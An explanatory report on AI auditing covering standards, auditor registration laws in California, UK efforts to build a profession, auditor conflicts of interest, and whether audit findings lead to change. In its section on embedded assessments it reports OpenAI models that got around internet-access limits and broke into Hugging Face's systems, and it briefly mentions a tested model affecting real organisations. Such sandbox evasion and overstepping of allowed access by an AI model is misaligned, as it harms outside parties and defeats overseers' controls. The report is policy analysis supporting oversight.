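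The framework matters to auditors mainly because others base more specific standards on it. AIUC-1, for example, draws on the framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and two catalogues of attacks on AI systems. Lam and colleagues use a separate NIST publication on bias to guide which kinds of bias a company's risk assessment should consider.

| | What it covers | Who judges | Result | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
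| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | A certification body, usually accredited | Certificate | At least yearly |
| SOC 2 | Controls over information systems | A licensed accountant | Report with an opinion | Usually yearly |
| AIUC-1 | An agent's behaviour and the controls around it | AIUC, with an audit firm | Certificate | Agent tests at least quarterly |
| NIST framework | How an organisation handles AI risk | Anyone, or nobody | None | No set schedule |

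A vendor that claims to "follow" the NIST framework may have hired outsiders to compare its practices with every outcome the framework lists, or may only have read the summary, so a customer would have to ask what the vendor did.

### What researchers' audits look like

AI auditing looks much less orderly in published research than in these standards. In a scoping review published in August 2026, Davis and colleagues looked for what they call system integration audits, which examine how AI systems fit together with other software, their users and their surroundings. Their example of an integration failure is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice partly because Boeing changed the control software without adequate review and pilots lacked training on it.

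The team searched six academic databases in November 2024 and added 77 documents from its own collection, for a total of 4,259. Three reviewers screened them, and 58 met the criteria. Of these, 45 percent used the word "auditor", and the review found that over half specified no explicit auditor role. At most two documents (fewer than 5 percent) cited an established standard or certification. About two-thirds proposed or described an approach instead of applying an existing one (65.5 percent in the review's results, "over 66%" in its discussion).

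Researchers also disagreed about what to examine. Davis and colleagues counted 33 qualities, such as transparency and robustness, with an average of seven per document. Although 69 percent of the documents included technical performance, an auditor who relied on one document could easily examine different things from an auditor who relied on another. Davis and colleagues conclude that this work resembles evaluation more than formal auditing.

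These percentages describe research papers and would be very misleading as estimates of commercial practice. Researchers can publish a new method, but a routine audit against ISO/IEC 42001 is not novel enough for a journal. Commercial auditors usually owe their clients confidentiality and have no reason to write papers. Only 5 percent of the 58 documents were industry white papers. The team also excluded ISO and IEEE standards, and the search ended before ISO published its rules for AI certifiers.

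Such a search can miss many audits. By the same month, Gerchick and colleagues had collected 116 bias audits, twice the number of documents in the review, all using criteria set by New York City's rules. Those audits were on employers' websites, where a search of academic databases wouldn't find them. Most would have been outside the review's subject anyway, because they measured impact ratios and not how the hiring tool worked with the rest of the employer's software.

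The review is better evidence of what audit methods exist. An auditor who wants to check how a model works with the PDF reader that supplies its input will find over 28 approaches, few of which anyone seems to have used repeatedly. The screening also shows that consistent judgement is hard. On the first 50 documents, the reviewers agreed 82 percent of the time about whether a document met their written criteria, and they then met every 100 documents to settle disagreements. Audit firms that compete for clients don't meet to settle their disagreements in this way.

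### Which tasks lack tools

Better software could make audits more consistent, since two auditors who run the same program on the same data should get the same number. Verma and colleagues list the lack of standard tools and metrics among the main obstacles to auditing AI. The shortage varies by task. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, interviewed 35 AI auditors and reviewed about 400 tools. They found plenty of tools for setting standards and evaluating systems, but much less support for discovering harms or getting anyone to act on the findings.

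Once an auditor has the CV tool's scores, free software can calculate the impact ratio in seconds. It takes longer to discover that applicants with foreign degrees are repeatedly left off the shortlist, to persuade the vendor to hand over six months of data, and then to get the vendor to change the tool.

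## Who the auditors are and who oversees them

Free software can calculate an impact ratio, but an auditor must decide whether a sample of forty applicants is large enough to rely on, and tell a paying client if its tool fails. Neither Britain nor any US state yet requires a licence for this work. California will require auditors to register starting in 2029.

### How many auditors there are

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) provides the earliest broad count, listing 438 people and 189 organisations. The people included advocates, academics and regulators as well as auditors. The study surveyed contacts at all 189 organisations and received 152 responses. Only 56 respondents, or 37 percent, had personally taken part in an audit of an AI system. If the same share held for all 438 people, the list contained about 160 auditors. That estimate may be high, because people who had done audits may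 have been more likely to respond.

Of the 56 respondents, 12 called themselves first-party auditors, 16 second-party and 11 third-party. Respondents could choose more than one label, so at least 17 chose none of these usual categories. The researchers also interviewed ten leading figures at about nine organisations. One of them, Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, said that "AI auditing isn't really a thing at this point".

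The British government has since produced the most detailed figures for any country covered here. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) estimates that 524 firms in the UK supply AI assurance goods or services. Of these, 84 specialise in it, up from 17 in a government study published in 2023. Much of that growth is probably real, but the two studies may have used different search methods. The other 440 are 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms and 33 companies that adopt AI and do assurance in-house.

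DSIT puts the AI assurance workforce at 12,572 people, 96 percent of whom work for the specialists and the AI developers. The other 215 firms share about 500 people, an average of just over two each, so AI assurance must be a sideline for many of them.

### Why 524 firms is not a number of audits

According to DSIT, the firms sell two main groups of products. One is consulting, training and help with procedures, and the other is technical tools for assessing AI systems. A firm can sell either without judging a system against written criteria.

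Suppose one supplier trains 200 HR managers in a year, another leases bias-testing software to 50 employers, and a third audits 12 CV tools. A market survey would count all three firms, but only the third has audited anything. Some of the 50 employers may use the software to audit their own tools, and the survey would not include those audits.

Revenue is no better a guide to the number of audits. DSIT estimates that the specialists add £360 million a year to the economy. They would do 720 audits a year if audits accounted for a tenth of that and cost £50,000 each, but 18,000 if audits accounted for half and cost £10,000 each. Neither pair of assumptions is absurd, and the results differ by a factor of 25.

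In New York, three of the 11 firms that did bias audits produced more than half of the reports, which a list of the firms wouldn't have shown.

Forecasts for the market are even weaker evidence of how much auditing goes on now. In 2024 DSIT estimated that the British market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing at its recent pace. Ten months later, DSIT's roadmap for the industry put the figure at £18.8 billion if Britain removes barriers to AI adoption. Both forecasts start from £1.01 billion in 2024, so they imply growth of about 18 and 30 percent a year. The roadmap's foreword also acknowledges that third-party firms are a relatively small part of the market.

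### What an auditor has to know

An audit of a hospital's sepsis alarm needs at least four kinds of knowledge. Somebody trained in testing models can measure what share of cases the alarm catches. Somebody trained in audit evidence will ask where the test records came from, and may find that the vendor left out two months when the alarm kept failing. A lawyer can say which rules on medical devices and discrimination apply. A nurse might notice that the alarm, though accurate, is nearly useless because it usually goes off after a doctor has already ordered antibiotics.

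Few people have all four skills. If one candidate in five had each skill, and the skills were independent, only one in 625 would have all four. Audits of important systems therefore usually need a team, and it makes more sense to assess the competence of the team as a whole than that of each member.

The AI auditing credentials on sale go to individuals. ISACA's Advanced in AI Audit is open only to people who already hold an audit qualification, such as ISACA's own Certified Information Systems Auditor. Its exam covers AI governance and risk, how organisations develop and run AI systems, and auditing tools and techniques. Because of the entry rule, holders should already know how to handle evidence. The rule also excludes engineers who have tested many models but never trained as auditors. An exam can show that someone knows what a biased sample is, but it can hardly show that they would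 notice one in a client's data.

Other credentials come from within the industry. The audit firm BABL AI runs a certificate course for AI auditors, and the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors is trying to organise the profession. BABL AI's founder, Shea Brown, also represented the association when he testified in favour of California's registration bill. In so young a field, it would be hard to find people who know enough to examine auditors and don't also run an audit firm, but relying on people who do gives audit firms a large say in who counts as qualified.

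There doesn't seem to be a combined count of people who hold these credentials. Such a count would be an unreliable measure of the supply of auditors, because some holders have never audited an AI system and some of the people best able to assess a frontier model have no audit credential.

### Britain's plan for a profession

DSIT published its roadmap in September 2025, after talking to assurance firms, their customers and regulators. According to *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, from the accountants' institute ICAEW, DSIT found problems with quality, skills and access to information, and found that assurers struggled to keep up with AI.

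To improve quality, the government considered certifying or registering individual auditors, certifying the processes they use, or accrediting the firms. According to the law firm Wiggin (2025), the government concluded in its roadmap that the market was too new for anyone to write general requirements for certifying organisations. It chose to start by building a profession.

This order makes some sense, because to certify a person, examiners only have to agree on what she should know. To certify a firm, they have to agree on what a good audit looks like, and the previous section gave reasons to doubt that anyone can yet. The weakness of certifying individuals is that they rarely control an audit. Even if an employee is properly trained and bound by a code of ethics, her manager can remove the worst finding from the report because the client complained.

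The roadmap set out four actions: a consortium to build the profession, a skills framework, guidance on what information developers should give to assurance providers, and a fund for new methods. The consortium began work in June 2026. It will run for an initial year under BCS, the professional body for IT, and will write a voluntary code of ethics, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. The other founding members include the national accreditation body, the national measurement laboratory, the standards publisher BSI and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation. Companies advise through a separate group led by techUK, a trade association.

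A year after the roadmap, techUK's *One year on* (2026) describes the code, the skills framework and the map of information access as still under way. It says that the sector still lacks an agreed competency framework, clear career paths and a professional body to uphold standards. Without such a body, an auditor who breaks a voluntary code faces few consequences beyond no longer being able to say that she follows it.

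The funding has also been slow. The UK government's *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels* said that applications for the £11 million fund would open in the spring, but in September 2026 techUK was still inviting members to discuss what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications". The National Physical Laboratory has, however, launched a Centre for AI Measurement, which is meant to give auditors common benchmarks.

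The work on access may matter most. Trained auditors can't do much if a developer gives them only marketing material, and guidance on good practice won't oblige the developer to share more. But a published list of what auditors normally receive would at least let customers ask why the auditors in a particular case received much less.

### When the client chooses and pays

A company that hires its own auditor can replace an auditor it dislikes. The auditor knows this, and so is under pressure to please the company even if nobody mentions it.

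Audit firms can have a strong financial incentive to soften a damning report. As a rough example, suppose a firm makes $100,000 a year in profit from a client it expects to keep for four more years. If a damning report would raise the chance of losing that client by 50 percentage points, honesty has an expected cost of $200,000. Softening the report costs nothing unless somebody finds out. With a 5 percent chance of discovery, the resulting loss would have to reach $4 million before honesty paid (200,000/0.05). If regular inspections raised the chance to 25 percent, a loss of $800,000 would be enough.

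The calculation ignores auditors' consciences, though lenient firms still tend to win business from stricter ones.

Reputation is supposed to prevent this. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that signed off on Enron's books and collapsed as a result. The example is slightly awkward because Andersen signed off despite having one of the most valuable reputations in the business.

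The 2022 field scan describes an early dispute in AI auditing. The hiring-software company pymetrics paid outside researchers to audit its screening tool. The researchers examined the tool's code, tested it on deliberately biased data, and published their methods and results, which is more than most clients allow. In an open letter, critics in the research community objected to pymetrics marketing the work as a "third-party audit", since the company had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors. The letter was about the label, so a reader could agree with it and still find the audit informative.

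Lawmakers can respond by banning particular ties between auditors and clients. They can forbid fees that depend on the result, stop auditors from judging systems they helped to build, and keep a company's former staff off its audit for a time. They can also limit how long one firm may audit the same client, as the EU does for platforms. Compliance with these rules is fairly cheap and easy to check. But the rules don't address the main problem, because they still let an auditor take an ordinary fee from a client who may not come back next year.

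Paying auditors from another source would do more. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that governments fund independent evaluators or arrange pooled funding, so that an evaluator needn't depend on any one developer, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). For example, ten developers could each pay $1 million a year into a fund, and a regulator could assign the auditors. A developer that received a harsh report then couldn't take its money to another auditor. But the regulator might assign auditors badly or favour firms it knows, and a bad choice would affect all ten developers.

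Another of Anthropic's proposals would let evaluators publish almost anything except confidential information, including complaints about how the developer behaved during the review. This would remove the veto that Anthropic held over METR's October review, though an auditor could still lose a client over what it published.

### What California will register

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Assembly Bill 1405 sets up a register of auditors, and Senate Bill 813 lets the state designate some of them as independent verification organisations. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) quotes the governor as citing concerns raised by "recent incidents".

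Both laws concern covered AI audits, which check the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. For example, if a California law required a company to respond when a chatbot user talks about suicide, an outside firm that checked whether the company's procedure works would be doing a covered audit. A laboratory that measured how good the chatbot is at chemistry probably wouldn't be.

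The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* shows that the bill's definition was much narrower in 2025, covering only audits that a state statute required an independent third party to perform. California had no such statute then, so that version would have had no audits to regulate. The Assembly committee reported in July 2026 that the state still had no such statute. The final version also covers audits that companies buy voluntarily.

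AB 1405 may restrict more people than legislators intended. The final text, printed in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses an AI system on behalf of a third party, but it forbids any unregistered "person" to conduct a covered audit. Read literally, this could stop a retailer's internal auditor from checking her employer's compliance, and she couldn't register unless she worked for a third party. The Government Operations Agency, which will run the register, could settle the question by regulation, ideally before January 2029.

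To register, an auditor pays an annual fee and submits its contact details, the California laws it audits under, any certifications it holds, a description of its services of up to 500 words, and its standard operating procedure. The procedure must name the standards the auditor applies and give the basis for any claim about the accuracy of its methods. The auditor can redact trade secrets.

There is no exam, and the law sets no minimum experience. It requires only that the people on an audit "collectively possess" the skills the audit needs, though the agency can add professional standards later. Until it does, registration will show only that a firm exists and has described itself. The state will say on its website that registration isn't an endorsement, but advertisements for covered audits must display the registration number, and some customers will surely mistake it for an endorsement.

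The rules on conduct are stricter. A registered auditor can't audit its own work or have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though reasonable pay for the audit doesn't by itself count as one. It can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked at the audited company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. While working on an audit, people can't seek or accept a job with the audited company.

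Auditors can accept a job with a company they audited the day after they finish. An earlier version of the bill would have made them wait 12 months. The change matters most for frontier AI, where the audited companies are also the most attractive employers. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer later has a reason to be lenient during the audit, even if they have not discussed a job with anyone.

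Auditors must give the client a signed report with the scope, results, limitations and suggested remedies for any deficiencies. The report must also list material gaps in the evidence or access they received. For example, if a vendor supplied scores for only two months out of six, the report must say so. A customer who gets to read it will then know how much weight to give it.

But the law doesn't require the company to show the report to anyone. The state will publish a list of auditors but no list of audits, so from 2029 a researcher should be able to find out how many AI auditors are registered in California, though not how many audits they do each year.

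### How California will supervise them

The agency can investigate a registered auditor when someone reports a violation. After giving the auditor a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision, the agency can remove it from the register. The agency can also refer the case to the attorney general. AB 1405 does not require the agency to inspect auditors or re-examine a sample of their work. It also sets no penalty for auditing without registering, although other California laws may apply.

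New York has already tried relying on complaints to police AI audits, with poor results. Outsiders may find it even harder to catch bad audits in California, because the reports can stay private. The client is the most likely to have read a bad report, but it has little reason to complain about a lenient auditor and more reason to complain about a harsh one.

Under AB 1405, an audit firm's employees can report misconduct to the state, and the firm may not stop them or retaliate. This is probably the law's most useful enforcement provision, because a junior auditor who saw a finding removed from a draft may be the only person outside the audited company who knows about it.

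Accountants also have to register, but a licensed accountant or accounting firm that follows its profession's own rules counts as meeting the law's requirements on independence and reports. The state's accountancy board investigates any complaint against them that the agency upholds. This avoids some duplication, because accountants already have licences and a disciplinary system, but an accounting licence doesn't show whether its holder can test a model.

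### Independent verification organisations

SB 813 creates a second, more selective status, the independent verification organisation, for auditors that the Government Operations Agency designates as having shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to work out how organisations apply, what criteria they must meet, and how it will suspend or drop them. The text sets no date for the first designation.

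The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. A designated organisation can accept payment from those companies at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. It must report every year on its methods, governance and funding. The agency must also consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

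SB 813 explicitly does not require any developer or user of AI to undergo an audit. The summer version of the bill would have created a commission to write two sets of standards for AI systems, one for minimum compliance with state law and an "advanced" one for systems that go well beyond it. Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and the power to write standards, so California will decide who is fit to assess AI systems but not what a system must do to pass.

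### Virginia and Washington

Virginia is further behind. Its law, HB 797, directs a legislative commission on technology to study how the state could license verification organisations and to recommend legislation. The Transparency Coalition, which also supported California's laws, expects that legislators could consider a bill in early 2027.

A federal proposal goes further than any of these states. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the draft would direct a Center for AI Standards and Innovation to license verification organisations, set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, and suspend or revoke licences. Large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed organisation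 twice a year and give it unredacted documents and access to staff.

The Center would also receive the audit results, refer suspected violations to the attorney general, and publish summaries across all the audits. It would therefore see the auditors' work, which California's agency normally won't. If one organisation passed every developer it examined while the others found problems, the Center could notice without waiting for a complaint.

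| | What an auditor needs | Who oversees it | Must anyone undergo an audit? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1405 | Registration | Government Operations Agency; accountancy board for accountants | No | Law; register due by 1 January 2029 |
| California, SB 813 | Designation, for a special status | Government Operations Agency | No | Law; criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
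| Virginia, HB 797 | Undecided; perhaps a licence | Undecided | No | Law ordering a study |
| Great American AI Act | A licence | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Large frontier developers, twice a year | Discussion draft |

Illinois has ordered audits of large developers without registering the people who will do them, the reverse of California's approach. The two systems could overlap in practice because both states require developers to publish a safety framework. A firm that checks a framework for Illinois may also be assessing controls needed under California law, and may have to register in California from 2029.

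### Is it too early to regulate auditors?

The strongest opposition to SB 813 came from the software industry. In a letter sent the day after the August amendments, the Business Software Alliance (2026) welcomed the changes but called the rest of the scheme premature. It argued that California was about to create an official class of auditors before deciding which uses of AI need outside verification or what an audit should examine. The Alliance feared that designating auditors this early could favour particular methods before anyone knew which ones work.

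The British government used a similar argument when it declined to certify assurance firms. But waiting has drawbacks too. The Assembly committee lists seven California bills that at some stage proposed independent audits, and by July none had become law with that requirement intact. The committee suggests a reason, quoting a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and other industry groups that called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". If legislators won't require audits until there are good auditors, and few people train as auditors until somebody requires audits, the state could wait a long time.

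Supporters made roughly this argument. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told the committee that there were no reliable standards for who is qualified to test advanced AI. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, quoted by MLex (2026), described the California laws as infrastructure for later audit requirements. Some registered supporters would profit from such requirements, including Eticas, which sells AI audits.

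The Business Software Alliance also complained that SB 813 sets too few requirements for auditors. Applicants don't need any minimum experience, a record of similar work, accreditation under a recognised scheme or proof that anyone has independently checked their methods. This is correct, and it's the strongest point in the letter. The agency could still add such requirements by 2028, but it doesn't have to. The Alliance would rather rely on international standards and existing accreditation, and it worries that state schemes will diverge. TechNet, another trade association, said Ohio and Connecticut have their own proposals.

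International accreditation would be easier for companies that sell in many countries, but it mostly covers how auditors conduct themselves, and it can't supply criteria for AI behaviour that standards bodies haven't yet written. The amended law goes partway toward the industry's position by requiring the agency to align its criteria with existing standards "to the extent practicable".

A third dispute concerns lawsuits. Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive. The Business Software Alliance says the law doesn't specify who identifies these standards or how, and that companies will feel obliged to buy audits in case they end up in court. It asked legislators to state that the lack of an audit can't by itself prove fault, but they didn't.

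Some pressure to buy audits may be fine if the audits are good. The effect depends on how much legal benefit a company gets from passing. If passing an audit fully protected developers from lawsuits, many more would want one, and a lenient auditor would be extremely valuable to them. The weaker rule in SB 813 still lets the injured person's lawyer ask how the auditor reached its verdict, which gives auditors a reason to keep proper records. AB 1405 requires them to keep those records for ten years.

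As an alternative to audits, the Business Software Alliance proposed that companies with high-risk AI run risk management programmes and assess the impact of their own systems. These measures are useful and cheaper than audits, but they leave the company judging itself. The Alliance's members don't all agree. The members listed in the letter include OpenAI, which according to Xinhua announced its support for both laws on the day Newsom signed them, and EY, which earns fees from auditing platforms.

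Illinois's audit duty begins on 1 January 2028. California has until the same date to set its designation criteria, and another year to open its register. The first auditors of frontier developers will probably start work before any state has checked who they are, which weakens the case for waiting.

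## What audits change and whether practice should wait for standards

The case for starting audits early assumes that audits do some good, which depends mostly on how other people respond to the findings. Suppose an auditor finds that a CV-screening tool marks down applicants with foreign degrees. The finding has to reach someone who can act on it, such as an employer who can cancel the contract or a regulator who can fine the vendor. The vendor then has to change the tool, and someone has to retest it, because the engineers might have corrected the scores only for the countries in the auditor's sample.

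An audit finding can fail to lead to change at any stage. Some New York employers, for example, have kept audit reports private, and a manager can tell an internal auditor that a problem is solved without anyone checking.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

*Gender Shades* (2018), an audit that no company had asked for, produced one of the few findings that researchers have followed through to a retest. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' facial-analysis software, which classified people in photos as male or female. Because the usual test collections consisted mostly of lighter-skinned faces, they built their own from 1,270 photos of members of parliament in three African and three European countries, and sorted them by sex and skin tone.

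All three programs were wrong about fewer than 1 percent of the lighter-skinned men but 21 to 35 percent of the darker-skinned women.

Buolamwini and Gebru named the companies they audited. In August 2018, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photos through newer versions of those companies' programs, and through programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered. They published the results as *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

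| Company | Darker-skinned women, first audit | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Everyone, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% wrong | 1.5% wrong | 0.5% wrong |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

The three companies named in the first audit, *Gender Shades*, had all improved, while Amazon and Kairos still had error rates like those three had at first. Amazon could have read *Gender Shades* and tested its own program. This suggests that naming a company does more than publishing a general warning, but the evidence isn't conclusive because nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos the first time. They may have improved too, from an even worse start.

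The retest also reused the original photos, which the companies knew about by then. A company could have tuned its program for portraits of politicians without making it much better at recognizing faces in security camera pictures. Some new photos would have made the retest more convincing.

Amazon disputed the results, arguing that guessing someone's sex is a different task from identifying them. The tasks do differ, but that doesn't explain why Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women was about 20 times Microsoft's on the same task. Diakopoulos points out that sound methods leave a company less room to contest what an audit means, and testing both companies' systems on the same photos limited Amazon's room to do so.

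In June 2020 IBM gave up general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year, and Microsoft said it wouldn't sell such software to US police until there was a national law. The companies made these decisions during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, so the audits were at most part of the reason. Error rates also couldn't settle whether to sell facial recognition, since a program that identifies everyone accurately may be more useful for surveillance than one that makes mistakes.

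### Which audits led to action

Most audits have had much less effect. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, mostly from computing conferences, and also examined work by journalists, civil society groups, regulators, law firms and consultancies. They searched audit reports and news stories for consequences such as fines, new policies or changes to a system. They called such effects "fairly uncommon", even though they counted media coverage as an effect.

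Academic audits often stopped at measurement. Among studies of products, models and algorithms, 32.5 percent of abstracts mentioned some form of "bias", but only 14 percent mentioned "accountability". Word counts are a crude measure, but the team also read the papers and found that they rarely included demands for any particular change.

Birhane and colleagues judged that journalists had the most effect. Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup contributed to legal and regulatory action, including a settlement in which the US Justice Department required Facebook to stop using a special audience tool for housing advertisements. Some civil society groups went to court themselves. The American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction against welfare cuts that an algorithm had set for people with developmental disabilities in Idaho. In these cases, a court or government department could force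 a change.

The successful audits also tended to name a particular system and ask for something specific. Critics cited by Birhane and colleagues say that ORCAA's audit of HireVue, whose scope the company had set, did neither very well. HireVue announced changes, including an end to facial analysis in its tools, but only after a privacy group filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission.

Outside academia, the review covered only a few well-known organisations and their best-known work, so it can't show how often such audits succeed. Any investigations by The Markup that were ignored, for example, would have been much less likely to be included. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025), summarising the review, describes audits outside academia as often leading to significant sanctions and changes. That is true of many cases in the review but may not be true of such audits in general.

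### What happened to findings about frontier models

The largest quantitative study of what happens after a finding is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026. Stephen Casper and three colleagues reviewed 449 reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might amount to a credible safety hazard under developers' own published safety frameworks. Most of the reports were probably evaluations rather than audits, but the frameworks gave the team something like an audit criterion to apply afterwards.

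Of the 211 findings, 179 met the team's threshold for significant risk. For 154 of those, or 86 percent, the team found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if it was a concrete measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, that the company had publicly linked to the finding.

That definition leaves out quiet repairs. Developers have fixed problems that government testers found before release, and a company has little reason to publicize a flaw it has just fixed. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, they would have dealt with 102 of the 179, or 57 percent, instead of the 14 percent visible to the public. The study therefore doesn't show how often developers respond, only that customers and regulators usually can't tell.

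Governments did little more in public. The Belfer Center team documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The EU's platform audits offer a contrast, because platforms have to respond publicly to their auditors' findings. Google's faults, such as untranslated terms and conditions, were far easier to fix than a model that helps hackers, but outsiders know what Google says it did about them, and the next auditor can check.

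Assessors who work inside a company can help get problems fixed sooner, because they may work near the engineers who can fix them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) identifies METR's March test of Anthropic's monitoring software as the first such assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems, and reports that the test found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Failures inside a developer can also harm outsiders. The paper describes an internal test in which OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But the public usually learns about repairs resulting from embedded assessments only if the developer allows it.

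### When a weak audit does harm

Critics of early auditing argue that audits without settled standards can be worse than none. A weak audit may reassure people who should be worried, and customers can't tell it from a good one. Birhane and colleagues use the term "audit-washing" for audits that create an impression of accountability without providing it. The firms that entered the market first also get to shape the rules.

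Whether false reassurance does harm depends on what people would have done without the audit. Suppose 100 employers each have their own CV tool, and 30 of the tools have a serious fault. Employers' own tests catch half of the faulty tools, a weak audit catches a fifth, and employers stop using any tool that fails. I made up these figures, and I assumed in the table that the two checks miss faults independently.

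| What employers do | Faulty tools still in use |
|---|---|
| Check nothing | 30 |
| Run their own tests | 15 |
| Rely on a weak audit and drop their own tests | 24 |
| Run their own tests and get a weak audit | 12 |

The weak audit makes things worse only when it replaces something better. Compared with no checks, it removes six faulty tools from use.

There is little direct evidence on how often this replacement happens. Most New York employers that lease a CV-screening tool probably never tested it for bias before the city's law, so a poor audit there is more likely to be useless than harmful. The danger is greater where good checks already exist. A hospital that tests its sepsis model on its own patients might stop because the vendor now has a certificate, even though it covers only how the vendor manages AI.

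Critics cite the HireVue case most often, and ORCAA's audit doesn't seem to have reassured them. They attacked the company for misrepresenting ORCAA's analysis. Job applicants may have been easier to reassure because they had less time to read audit reports.

Audits can give false reassurance even when standards are settled, so waiting for standards would not solve that problem. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, certified the quality system of PIP, a French company that made breast implants. In 2010, French inspectors discovered that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone. The company had deceived its auditors for years, in a field with detailed rules and approved certifiers. Surprise inspections and tests of the implants might have exposed the deception.

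The complaint that customers can't tell good audits from bad has better support. New York City's enforcers missed most of the potential violations that state auditors found in the same companies' posted bias audits. If a regulator can miss that much, an employer has little chance of telling which of two audit firms is better.

Disclosure can remedy some of this without a standard. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations*, from the US government's telecommunications and internet policy agency, emphasises that auditors should disclose their scope and methods, particularly when benchmarks vary. A customer who sees that an audit of a CV tool used two months of scores and ignored age can at least ask for more. One commenter to the NTIA wanted audits to come as close as possible to a yes-or-no question, since auditors might be liable for false assurance. That would make mistakes easier to prove in court,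 but it would suit AI badly for now, because an auditor may need to report that a tool passed for sex and that the vendor had too little data to judge race.

### Who writes the first rules

Early providers are already drafting the rules, so the fear that they will shape them is well founded. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that evaluate AI, has written AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluation. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds gaps in it. The check on evaluators' past jobs misses recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. Evaluators must disclose ownership by a competitor of the company they assess, but the text doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. AEF-1 also can't stop a developer from influencing a report by hinting that a harsh evaluator won't get access again.

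These gaps are serious, and evaluators may find the last one especially hard to close. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, many assessors are small and could easily become financially dependent on the companies they evaluate. Such an organisation would find it hard to write strict rules about money or access.

AI Evaluator Forum's later open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), sets firmer limits for evaluators who work inside companies. It rules out ownership or governance by frontier companies, other significant business with them, and payment that depends on the findings. It also calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators had signed the letter by early October, according to Johnson's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*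 (2026).

The companies being assessed are also proposing how audits should work. In May, OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which shared lessons the company hoped would inform emerging standards. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The idea came partly from an essay by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who proposed a body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers.

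The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US digital rights group, warned in September about capture and "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies by making it hard for others to compete. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports this warning and the group's observation that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk. If the first standards cover only hacking and biological weapons, an auditor could follow them fully without checking whether a model discriminates against job applicants.

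Early rules needn't last, though. Legislators can overrule the first providers, and California's rules for registered auditors already cover two of the gaps that Bak-Coleman found, on recent employment and pending job offers. But the state's register may not open until 2029, and a lot of auditing could happen before then.

### Why standards need some practice first

The main reply to the critics is that auditors have to do the work before anyone can write a good standard for it. According to OpenAI, many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and prompted them as a user would. A standard written then would probably have specified lists of questions. An agent could have answered them all acceptably and still broken into another company's systems when given tools and a long task.

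Practice has already produced better rules. The US government began comparing demographic groups in its facial recognition tests only after *Gender Shades* was published, and the UK AI Security Institute changed its default internet settings only after a model it was testing affected real organisations. The institute hadn't thought of the internet rule in advance, despite having every reason to, so a standards committee might have missed it too.

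The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, takes the middle position that evaluation methods and tools should advance alongside longer-term standards. Its members benefit from flexible rules, but the position is sensible. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, from the more sceptical Center for Democracy and Technology, also concedes that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want are still very hard to build. A strict standard adopted now could force every auditor to use the same doubtful test.

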